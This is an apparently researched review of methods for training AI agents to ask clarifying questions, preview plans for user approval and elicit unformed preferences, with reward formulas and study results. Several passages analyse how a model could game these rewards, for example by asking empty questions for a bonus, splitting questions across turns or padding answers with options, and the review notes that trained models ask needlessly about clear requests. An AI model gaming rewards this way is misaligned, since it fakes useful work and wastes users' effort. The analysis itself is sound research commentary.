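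The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training. The system limits IG to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3. The other term depends on whether the request is ambiguous, according to a label in the training data:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

In one of the financial questions, the user wants the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, when the amount was 73,260. Suppose the frozen copy gives this answer a probability of 40 percent without the user's reply and 90 percent after the user specifies the year. IG is then ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 0.81, which adds 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.24 to the reward.

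| Behaviour | Final answer | Value of reply | Decision to ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, answers correctly | 1 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 1.54 |
| Guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Asks for more context, learns nothing, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

A lucky guess now scores less than half as much as a checked answer. During training, the system rescales the value of the reply separately from the other two terms, so these totals show which behaviour it favours but not exactly how strongly.

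The example also shows how a model could exploit the term for deciding to ask. Any question about an ambiguous request earns the 0.3, even one that recovers nothing. Only the value of the reply and the final answer give the model a reason to ask a specific question. Li and colleagues tested what each term contributes by removing it from the training of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Extra terms in the reward | Answer score | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
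|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 79.5% | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Value of reply only | 73.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Decision to ask only | 74.4% | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 68.3% | 8.7% | 3.5% |

When rewarded only for its final answer, the model asked questions about just 9 percent of the ambiguous requests, even though a simulated user could reply. The reward term for deciding to ask produced most of the asking, and the term for the value of the reply improved the answers. Without the decision term, about twice as many of the questions failed, often because the model answered its own question or just restated the request.

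When the model in training, rather than the frozen copy, scored its questions, it asked about only 23 percent of ambiguous requests and its answer score fell to 60.7 percent. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Measuring what a question reveals about the goal

For agents that use tools, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model to ask the questions. This clarifier follows an agent through simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. After each tool result, it can ask the user something or declare that no question is needed. Its Information Gain Reward is

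R = (1/L) · [ln P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − ln P(goal | conversation)]

The goal is a written description of everything the user wants, and L is its length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. A model that stays silent earns a reward of 0. By step 200 of training, the average reward was about 0.15, so the exchange made each token of the goal about 16 percent more likely.

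CIGAsk removes only the user's reply from the comparison, whereas this formula also removes the question. In principle, a clarifier could therefore earn a reward by repeating details from the conversation in its question, if that makes the description of the goal more likely. The clarifier also scores its own questions, which worked badly in CIGAsk. Deng and colleagues argue that the reward should reflect the clarifier's own uncertainty, and the clarifier's rewards rose steadily in their experiment. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which approach is better.

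This reward discourages asking every time, because an irrelevant exchange usually makes the goal less likely and so scores lower than asking nothing. Training cut the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6 percent without a clarifier to 27.3 percent with the trained one. Most of this gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the 50 tasks. When training used a judge's rating of question quality as the reward instead, one of the five agents did worse than it had with no clarifier.

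### Rewards based on a list of gaps

Developers who remove details from a request can list what is missing and reward a model for asking about it. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) does this with AskBench, a method that turns ordinary test questions into incomplete ones. A judge model compares each of the assistant's questions with the list of missing details, or rubric.

| Assistant's behaviour | Reward |
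|---|---|
| Asks about every item on the list | 1.0 |
| Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
| Asks about none of them | −0.8 |
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

The penalties discourage early guesses, generic questions and endless questioning, but the reward may encourage the assistant to spread its questions over several turns. Two questions that each cover half of the list earn 1.6 in total, while one question that covers the whole list earns 1.0. Only the limit on turns restrains this behavior.

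Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on incomplete questions from 33 to 62 percent. The share of answers it gave after resolving every gap in the question rose from 21 to 68 percent. Asking better questions can't explain the whole gain in accuracy, because the model's score on complete medical exam questions also rose, from 65 to 94 percent.

Trinh and colleagues used a similar reward to train Qwen3 32B on HiL-Bench. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is hard to train on directly because it doesn't score individual questions. So they gave 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they added the share of gaps the agent had found.

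The agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps scores −2.6. It gains 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for the useful questions and 0.8 for coverage, but loses 46 × 0.1 = 4.6 for the others. Asking nothing scores 0, and finding the same four gaps in four questions scores 2.0. The reward is still lenient, because with five gaps, each new one found adds 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, enough to offset the penalty for five wasted questions. A question therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-six chance of finding a new gap.

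Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 unseen tasks of both kinds. Each version improved in precision, recall and pass@3 on the kind of task it was trained on. Both also improved on the other kind, but by less. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself.

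What the model learned transferred between databases and software, so it probably did not just memorise the information typically missing in one field. But every task was missing information, and tasks in both fields used the same tool for asking questions. The model could have learned that asking this tool specific questions usually helps, which would improve its results in both fields even if it were no better at recognising incomplete requests. A test that included complete tasks would help show whether the model had learned to recognise incomplete requests or only to use the tool.

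### Learning what users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to avoid questions that users can't answer. CLARITI writes questions for a separate coding agent before the agent starts work.

To find out which information is relevant, researchers removed different kinds of detail from software problem reports and measured how well the presence of each kind predicted a successful repair. Error information, such as an error message or a record of where the program crashed, was the strongest predictor, with nearly twice the weight of details about how to implement the repair. An error message can lead the agent straight to the faulty code. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

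Vijayvargiya and colleagues also say that the information people most often leave out is not the most useful, but their figures are inconsistent. They write that expected behaviour is missing from 65 percent of vague reports, whereas in their table that figure is for error information. If the table is right, the most common omission is also the most useful one to ask about.

A question counted as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things users could see or do, such as copying an error message or running a command, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal workings. As the number of questions grew, the answerable share fell and the agent's success levelled off. Once the questions cover what the user knows, further questions only add work for the user and irrelevant text for the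 agent.

CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, which a judge model checks in this order:

1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer. Without this check, a model told that a build fails with exit code 1 could ask for the exit code and get credit for an answerable question.
2. **Diversity:** the share of questions that are not close copies of others, including questions about other reports. This stops the model from asking everyone for their software version.
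3. **Answerability:** the share of questions that the complete report answers, which discourages questions about internal details.
4. **Relevance:** the average importance of the information requested, which stops the model from concentrating on easy but unhelpful questions.

If a set of questions fails one check, it gets no credit for that check or any later one, so a model can't compensate for redundant questions by making them easy to answer.

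On 250 shortened reports, the same coding agent worked with questions from different models:

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, complete report supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but asked 41 percent fewer questions. It recovered 75 percent of the performance lost to the missing details. Only about 37 percent of each model's questions were answerable, which is roughly 1.1 answerable questions per problem for CLARITI and 1.9 for GPT-5. CLARITI probably needed fewer answers because 26 percent of its questions asked for error information, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's.

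Success fell to 24.4 percent when the reward left out answerability and to 32.0 percent when it left out relevance. But answerability alone isn't enough. Before reinforcement learning, 38 percent of the model's questions were answerable, yet the agent solved only 24.2 percent of the problems.

### Questions about complete requests

A model that learns to ask more often may also ask when nothing is missing. Three of the training methods have results for both kinds of request, though on different tests:

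| Method and test | Asks if incomplete or ambiguous, before → after training | Asks if clear, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM, questions about a passage | 16% → 53% | 10% → 28% |
| CIGAsk, questions about financial tables | 0% → 87% | 0% → 26% |
| AskBench, instructions for agents | 65% → 94% | 0% → 38% |

How often a model asks about clear requests matters most when such requests are common. In CIGAsk's financial test, about 16 percent of requests are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of the requests it asks about would be clear. The penalty for asking about clear requests evidently wasn't enough to prevent this. The same method did much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81 percent of ambiguous requests and 3 percent of clear ones.

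AskBench's reward has no such penalty. All of its training requests had gaps, so asking first was always right. The 38 percent is a rough estimate. Every figure reported for clear requests in this test is a multiple of one-eighth, so there were probably only eight such requests, and the trained model asked questions in response to three of them.

A low rate of asking can also be a bad sign. When Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on NQ Open, a set of real Google searches, it asked questions on 9.4 percent of them, which they took as evidence of restraint. But over half of the questions in AmbigQA, which come from the same searches, were ambiguous, so the model may have missed most of the ambiguous searches.

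### Training with simulated users

All of these results come from experiments with simulated users, whose behaviour affects what a model learns. If a simulated user describes its whole goal whenever the model asks for more details, the model can get the top score by asking the same vague question every time. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulated user that reveals information only in response to a specific, relevant question. In CIGAsk, the simulated user gives one detail at a time and responds to a vague question by asking the model to be specific.

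Wrong replies from the simulated user also harm training. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's rate of asking about ambiguous requests fell from 87 to 46 percent. They checked eight of the small model's replies by hand, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. A medium-sized model got all eight right, and CIGAsk trained with it performed almost as well as with GPT-4o.

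Of these methods, only CollabLLM was also tested with real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid online workers write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained version. Compared with the original model, the trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. It cut the time by 15.6 percent compared with the instructed model, so the instruction alone made the work about 6 percent slower than with the original.

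The participants rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have preferred them. Their comments help explain the difference in time. One person complained that the instructed model kept asking the same questions. The trained model also sometimes asked for information it already had, but another participant said its questions raised things they had never thought of. Tests that use a simulated user with a fixed goal can't measure this benefit, which goes beyond recovering a forgotten detail.

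## Showing plans and examples of behaviour for approval

Training can make a model better at asking questions, but the model can still ask only about choices it recognises. If it has always read "quarter" as "calendar quarter", it won't ask the manager which kind is meant. A preview can expose the mistake because the agent has to write down what it intends to do, and the manager can then check it.

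### From request to approved plan

To prepare a plan, the agent reads the request and inspects what it can, such as the files in the shared folder, without changing anything. It then lists the steps it intends to take. The agent doesn't start to carry out the plan until the user has edited the list, commented on it or approved it.

Magentic-UI is a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and reads files. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can edit the agent's plan or comment on it before the agent takes any action. They can also pause the agent later or take over the browser. The agent asks for approval again before any action that may be irreversible, and users can set how often it needs their approval.

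Some commercial assistants keep the plan in the chat. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes GitHub Copilot and Gemini Deep Research as systems in which the user reads a plan and requests changes by message. The user therefore has to describe a correction instead of editing the step directly.

For the manager's report, a plan might have four steps: export the sales records, total them for January to March and each later quarter, build the table, and email it to the board. The second step shows the manager which quarters the agent has chosen. The fourth may also surprise the manager, if they had meant to send the report personally. The agent might not have asked about either step because it didn't recognize that there was a choice to make.

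But if the second step reads "add up the sales by quarter", the plan has the same gap as the request. The plan may also omit how the agent will treat refunds or convert currencies. The user can see a default only if the agent describes the step in enough detail to distinguish it from the alternatives. And a plan can't show a choice that arises later, such as which of several shirts to return, unless the agent has already opened the order history.

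### What coding agents leave unwritten

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this detail coding agents spell out. They collected 163 requests for bug fixes and new features from 31 software projects, along with the changes developers made in response. From these they worked out what each request had left implicit and what a sufficient plan would contain.

One request is to fix a reported bug in the data tool OpenRefine, where importing tab-separated files removes spaces from the ends of values even when the user has turned trimming off. The request doesn't mention that comma-separated files must keep behaving as before. If the plan were only to "stop the importer from trimming spaces", someone approving it couldn't tell whether the handling of comma-separated files would change too. A plan to change only the code for tab-separated files would make that clear.

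Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode attempted each task twice with each of six models. Another model then checked how much of the expected plan appeared in the record of each run.

| Agent | Where to edit | How to make the change | Constraints and validation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

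Claude Code's records usually show which part of the program it meant to change, but they contain fewer than half of the constraints and checks. The missing constraints are a problem because they can include what must stay the same, which the user often knows when the agent doesn't.

OpenCode wrote down the least and solved slightly more tasks than the others. Low coverage gives the user fewer chances to object, but it doesn't mean the work is wrong, since agents evidently get some decisions right without recording them.

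Zhou and colleagues examined records of agents working alone, including their edits and tests, not plans written for a user. A short plan might omit even more than these records did. But an agent told to prepare a plan for approval might state constraints that it would otherwise leave out.

### Whether people notice a flawed plan

A detailed plan helps only if the user notices its flaws. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 paid online workers. Each used an assistant for six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card, booking a television repair, changing alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The plans for the first three tasks were flawed, and the rest were correct.

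The researchers assigned about 60 people to each of four conditions. In two conditions, participants could add, delete, split and reword the plan's steps, and in the other two they had to accept the plan unchanged. Half of each group then watched the assistant carry out the plan by itself. The other half reviewed every action and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

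| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights (correct plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

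Involving users made no significant difference on average, but it mattered in some tasks. The plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it never made the second transaction. Users could have fixed this by splitting the step, but few of those who could edit the plan got the right result, even though the tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

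In the alarm task, by contrast, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it significantly lowered success. Editing raised the currency plan's average quality score from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered the average for all three plans that were already correct.

In the trip task, the plan was correct but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who reviewed the actions could correct this. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very old, so current agents should make far fewer such errors. The way people reviewed the plans is more likely to be similar with current agents.

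Participants also reported whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each flawed one. Letting people edit did not make their trust more accurate. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest the plans were convincing because they had a clear structure and covered most of the request. One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

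Some of this trust was reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan led to the right result 78 percent of the time without any help. The currency plan is a better test of misplaced trust because it never worked unless someone changed it. Of the people who couldn't edit it, 80 to 89 percent trusted it.

These participants were looking for mistakes in someone else's task, and the mistake in the currency plan concerned a rule of the software. A manager who works with fiscal quarters every day might notice "January to March" more readily. But taking part in planning increased participants' mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and lowered their confidence in the plan.

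### Editing the plan during the work

Participants in that experiment couldn't return to the plan once the assistant had started, even if an action revealed a missing step. Cocoa, a document editor with a built-in agent for researchers, removes this restriction. The user highlights a question in a project document, and the agent suggests several plans. The user picks one, edits its steps and assigns each to the agent or themselves. They can run the whole plan or one step at a time, correct a result such as a list of papers, and rerun the steps that depend on it. If an edit makes later steps incoherent, the system replaces them.

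Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared Cocoa with a chat window connected to the same GPT-4o agent. Sixteen researchers used both systems for questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat, but their ratings did not differ significantly for ease of use or the usefulness of the results. With Cocoa, they spent less of the session reading output (34 percent, against 54 percent with chat) and more of it correcting results.

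Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and added 12. They made some of these changes after seeing results. One researcher reran a search to cover preferred publication venues, and another added a final step after reading the agent's summaries. A plan that users can reopen therefore lets them add requirements they discover during the work, which approval at the start can't capture. But the study compared Cocoa with ordinary chat, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if Cocoa were compared with an agent that simply displayed an editable plan first.

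Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. They kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory, especially decisions about the main idea of a project. In the laboratory they had given the agent almost every step, partly because time was short.

An editable plan is of little use if the agent doesn't follow the edits. Three participants in the *Magentic-UI* (2025) user study complained that the agent had not included their changes to the plan. Requirements can also change while people supervise. In the study for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, and the researchers adjusted what counted as a correct result to match the changes users made.

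He, Kim and colleagues studied how best to correct a plan with many connected steps. Their prototype shows the plan as a diagram in which each box is a subtask for a specialised agent. Users can edit boxes and connections directly, or comment on the whole plan or a selected part. They can also have a model merge several boxes or split one.

Thirteen people from a research laboratory repaired flawed plans for questions such as the average number of chapters in a *Harry Potter* book. They used the full prototype for four questions and, for the other four, a simpler version that allowed only comments on the whole plan and basic edits. The simpler version led to slightly more correct answers (37 of 52, compared with 33 of 52), but the difference is too small to show that the extra tools did harm. People found merging and splitting parts of a plan with a model's help the easiest way to edit, but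 this ease did not produce better plans.

The researchers then tested the model's part separately, using 1,150 plans that they had deliberately broken and a precise instruction for repairing each one. For the mathematics problems, they also ran the repaired plans and checked the answers:

| Repair | Model rewrites whole plan | Model rewrites selected part | Model writes a list of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
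| Add a step | 86% | 13% | 27% |
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 91% |
| Assign another agent | 86% | 80% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 17% |
| Average | 84% | 55% | 55% |

Rewriting only the selected part worked about as well as a full rewrite for rewording a step, assigning another agent or merging consecutive steps. It usually failed when the repair had to add a step or merge parallel ones, partly because the model was given only the part it was rewriting. When it was also given the rest of the plan, its average rose to 66 percent.

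One participant compared commenting on the whole plan to "rolling a dice", fearing that the model would damage steps that were already right. In the tests, a full rewrite left an average of at least 97 percent of the other steps unchanged for every kind of repair. Real users' comments are less exact than the test instructions, so the fear has some basis. An interface could reduce it by highlighting what changed, so the user doesn't have to reread the whole plan.

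### Showing one input and its output

A user judging a plan has to imagine what its steps will produce. A worked example shows the result for one case, so the user doesn't have to imagine it. TiCoder, a research system that predates today's coding agents, uses such examples to clarify requests for code.

TiCoder, described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), has a model write several possible programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree, as ClarifyGPT does. It then shows the user a test, which pairs one such input with an expected output, instead of asking a question in words. The user answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the input should never occur. In one version, a user who rejects a test can also supply the correct output. TiCoder discards programs that conflict with the answer and chooses another test if necessary.

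*Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." The request doesn't specify what to do with duplicates. Suppose the model has written three programs:

| Program | "apple, pear" and "pear, plum" | "apple, pear, pear" and "pear, pear, plum" | "apple, pear, pear" and "pear, plum" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists each shared item once | pear | pear | pear |
| Matches copies one for one | pear | pear, pear | pear |
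| Keeps every copy from the first list | pear | pear, pear | pear, pear |

The first pair of lists can't distinguish the three programs because they all give the same output for it. For the second pair, the system can show the output "pear, pear" and ask whether it is right. If the user says no, only the first program remains. If the user says yes, two programs remain, and the third pair of lists can distinguish them. The user doesn't have to anticipate the ambiguity or know the technical terms for it.

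The same approach would work for the manager. The agent could show an invoice dated 15 November with the label "Q4", and a manager whose financial year begins in October would see at once that it should be "Q1". But that invoice wouldn't show how the agent handles refunds, which would need a separate example. And if every program the model writes treats "Pear" and "pear" as different items, the programs don't disagree, so the system, like ClarifyGPT, wouldn't check this choice with the user.

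TiCoder users often had to look at only one or two tests. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) found that the first test matched the intended behaviour for 61 percent of the problems in one set of short Python problems and 73 percent in another, and that finding a match took an average of 1.7 and 1.5 tests respectively. *Intent Formalization* summarises a later study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and with less mental effort.

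Another advantage of an approved test over an approved plan is that the computer can rerun the test after every change to the program, while nobody can check a step written in ordinary language so mechanically. Tests suit work with definite right answers, but to find out whether a manager likes the look of a report, the agent would need to show a draft.

### When approval becomes routine

People who approve many plans may stop reading them. He, Kim and colleagues saw signs of this within individual sessions. Participants often checked intermediate results at first, but in the second half they rushed to finish and accepted results that looked plausible. The sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, so tiredness probably explains much of the decline in checking. The study doesn't show what happens over months of ordinary use.

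Better agents could make the problem worse by giving people less practice at finding errors. When the same researchers had three models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5. Someone reviewing GPT-5-mini's plans would find a fault in only one of every 40. These were technical faults, such as missing connections between steps, and a plan without them can still use the wrong quarters.

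The value of a review depends on how often the user notices the mistake. In the manager's example, a silent guess leads to an average of 18 minutes of rework. If reading the plan takes 3 minutes and the manager always notices the wrong quarters, the review saves 15 minutes. If the manager notices them 20 percent of the time, the review prevents an average of 3.6 minutes of rework and saves only 0.6 minutes overall. At 11 percent, it prevents about 2 minutes of rework, which is less than the time spent reading. The 20 and 11 percent rates are the shares of people who distrusted the currency plan in the two groups that couldn't edit it.

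One remedy is for the agent to mark its assumptions, for instance by writing "January to March (assumed, not specified in your request)" at the top of the plan. The manager can then check one line instead of every step. But the agent can mark only the assumptions it has identified, so this remedy gives up the main advantage of a plan over a question, which is that a plan can also reveal the others. Unmarked steps may even look more certain than they would if nothing were marked.

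A second model that reviews the plan independently could find some of the unmarked choices. The coding extension by Fang and colleagues found many decisions this way, but it listed more than six per small task. A list that long should put the most consequential choices first, or users will skim it as they would the plan.

Another remedy is to interrupt the user only for consequential steps, as Magentic-UI does for potentially irreversible actions. The manager then doesn't have to approve every search and calculation. But building the table with calendar quarters is reversible, so the agent would first stop when it is about to email the board. If it then asks only "Send the report?", the manager may approve the email without learning that the table uses calendar quarters. The request for approval should therefore repeat the assumptions the action depends on.

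Users also differ in how much they want to approve. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with 31 kinds of preference about how an agent should behave. Some want to confirm every action, some want to confirm related actions together, and others want the agent to proceed silently. It treats wanting information as separate from wanting control, so a user may want to know which tool the agent will use and why without having to approve it.

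Four models had to infer these preferences from an earlier conversation. Model judges rated how well the agents' behaviour matched the preferences on a five-point scale. The agents scored 3.28 without the conversation and 3.88 with it. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 3.14 to 4.15, but Kimi K2 improved only from 3.32 to 3.46. Some of the improvement may come from the instructions, which also differed between the two conditions. Because the researchers defined the preferences themselves, the results don't show how many real people hold each one.

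An agent that learns a user's habits could skip many needless confirmations, but habits from low-risk work are weak evidence of what the user wants in riskier work. For example, a manager who is happy for the agent to rename files without checking first has not agreed to let it email the board that way.

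## Showing drafts when users have not yet formed their requirements

A manager can spot a mistake in an agent's plan for a report only if they know what the report should do. If they haven't decided whether it is for the tax adviser or the sales team, they can't tell the agent whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters. The agent could instead show small tables of both side by side, or mention that the company's tax return follows the fiscal year. The manager's reaction can then become a requirement.

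*DimSteer* (2026), which presents a writing tool, connects this with the old interface-design principle that people find it easier to recognise a suitable option than to recall and describe one. A writer may not know that they want a warmer message until the tool offers warmth as something to adjust.

### Questions, examples and written instructions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment comparing several ways of drawing out preferences. In its approach, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 interviewed each person for five minutes using open questions, yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph of instructions instead. To learn which email addresses a website should accept, GPT-4 could ask which special characters to allow, ask whether to allow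 subdomains, or show an address and ask whether it was acceptable. Two other tasks concerned which articles a person would read and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

The 388 participants then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's own answers. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written instructions in all three tasks, although the bread task had too few participants to establish a difference. For email addresses, only the invented examples significantly improved GPT-4's predictions compared with having no information about the person.

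Written instructions made the email predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but accepted "user@domain.edu" when later shown it. The experiment can't show whether this person had forgotten about university addresses or had never had a view on them.

### How DiscoverLLM represents an unformed preference

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user to represent people who haven't yet decided exactly what they want. It starts with a few general requirements and can't state the specific ones until something in the conversation brings them up.

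The requirements form a tree that runs from general to specific. Claude Sonnet 4.5 builds the tree from a finished story, article or drawing by first listing the specific requirements the work meets. It then generalises them in stages and links each general requirement to the more specific ones below it. For a poem, one branch might run from "an animal" to "a pet", "a cat" and "a tabby cat", and another from "a poem" to "a haiku". Gemini 3 Flash simulates the user.

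If *I* is the set of requirements that the user has discovered so far, the ones they could discover next are

R(*I*) = {*v* : parent(*v*) ∈ *I*, *v* ∉ *I*}

A response can make an undiscovered requirement available if the requirement is directly below a discovered one. To do so, the response must include a draft that satisfies the requirement or ask about it specifically. Each near miss adds to a running score, and when the score passes a random threshold, the requirement moves from undiscovered to emerging, or from emerging to discovered. A user can only hint at an emerging requirement, for instance by asking for "maybe a smaller animal".

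The reward for a response is the number of requirements that it helps the user discover, minus a penalty for length. The penalty is zero up to a set length and never exceeds 1. Here is how a conversation could go for a user who asks for a poem with an animal, leaving out near misses:

| Assistant's response | What the user discovers | Reward before length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A poem about a dog | They want a pet | 1 |
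| "What type of pet?" | Nothing | 0 |
| Opening lines about a parrot, a rabbit and a cat | They want a cat | 1 |
| Three cat poems, one of them a haiku | They want a haiku | 1 |
| Haikus about a black, a white and a tabby cat | They want a tabby cat | 1 |

After the dog poem, the user knows that they want a pet but can only ask for "another type of pet". The open question fails because the user hasn't thought about types of pet. A question that offered a cat as an option could have worked.

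Under this rule, if the assistant's first response were a haiku about a tabby cat, the user would discover only "a pet" and "a haiku", because "a cat" can be discovered only after "a pet". A real person might accept that poem at once, so the model may undervalue a good first guess. The reward also favours long lists of options, because a very long response that reveals one requirement scores 0, the same as a short one that reveals nothing, and every further requirement adds a full point.

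### What training with this user achieved

Kim and colleagues used the reward to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. Compared with the best alternatives, training raised the discovery score by about 10 percent in relative terms and made conversations 32 percent shorter. The gain in score varied by task. Qwen's score for creative writing rose from 39.0 to 45.2, while Llama's for technical writing did not improve. Every simulated conversation had five turns, so the conversations were shorter because the model wrote less text, not because the user reached the goal in fewer exchanges.

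The comparisons also show that questions can fail when the user can't answer them. Instructing Llama to help users discover what they wanted lowered its score for drawings from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mostly asked questions the simulated user couldn't answer. The same instruction raised Qwen's score for creative writing from 35.2 to 39.0, because Qwen offered concrete options. CollabLLM, which learned mainly to ask clarifying questions, scored below the original Llama on all three tasks. These results are partly guaranteed by the design of the simulated user, which can't answer an open question about something it hasn't discovered.

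An assistant also has to stop offering options at the right point. In creative writing, the original Qwen almost always produced one draft and kept revising it. A version trained only to imitate successful conversations explored too much, and in 43 percent of three-turn stretches it only asked questions or offered options. The version with the highest discovery score alternated more between the two approaches. In one conversation about a story whose corporate fugitive is secretly the chief executive, the user was vaguely unhappy with the setting. The original model changed minor details, while a trained one offered three different directions, and the user recognised that they wanted a cyberpunk story.

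Kim and colleagues then had 75 paid online workers write a story, poem or personal essay with the original Qwen, the instructed version or a trained one. Of those who used the trained version, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original and 72 percent for the instructed version. With about 25 people per group, the trained version's lead over the original is one person. The participants' comments are more informative. Some felt that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking", and others found its options "overwhelming".

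### Some preferences need examples and others need explanations

In DiscoverLLM, a draft or a sufficiently specific question can reveal any requirement. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that what helps depends on the kind of feature the user has to judge. Their model of a user, COPREF, borrows three categories from economics:

| Kind of feature | What the user needs to form a preference | Example |
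|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The price of a jacket |
| Experience | Examples to react to | A film that builds tension slowly |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

Someone buying their first hiking boots can give a price limit but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain a boot can handle. The agent would then need to explain lug depth before it could usefully ask which depth they prefer.

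To test the categories, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference, so the study shows that people could then answer, but not that their answers would have led to a sweater they liked.

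Their benchmark, COSHOP, measures whether agents provide this help. An agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper then chooses one, judging the items only by features they have formed a preference about. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

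Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it had all the shopper's preferences from the start, and 27.6 percent when it had to help the shopper form them. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 percent of the time when questions could settle every feature, and 27.7 percent when some required examples or explanations. None of the five models exceeded 56 percent in any of the three catalogues.

Asking many questions early worked badly. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, and it ended 37 percent of its conversations after two turns. It used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said clearly. No model explained technical features without being asked.

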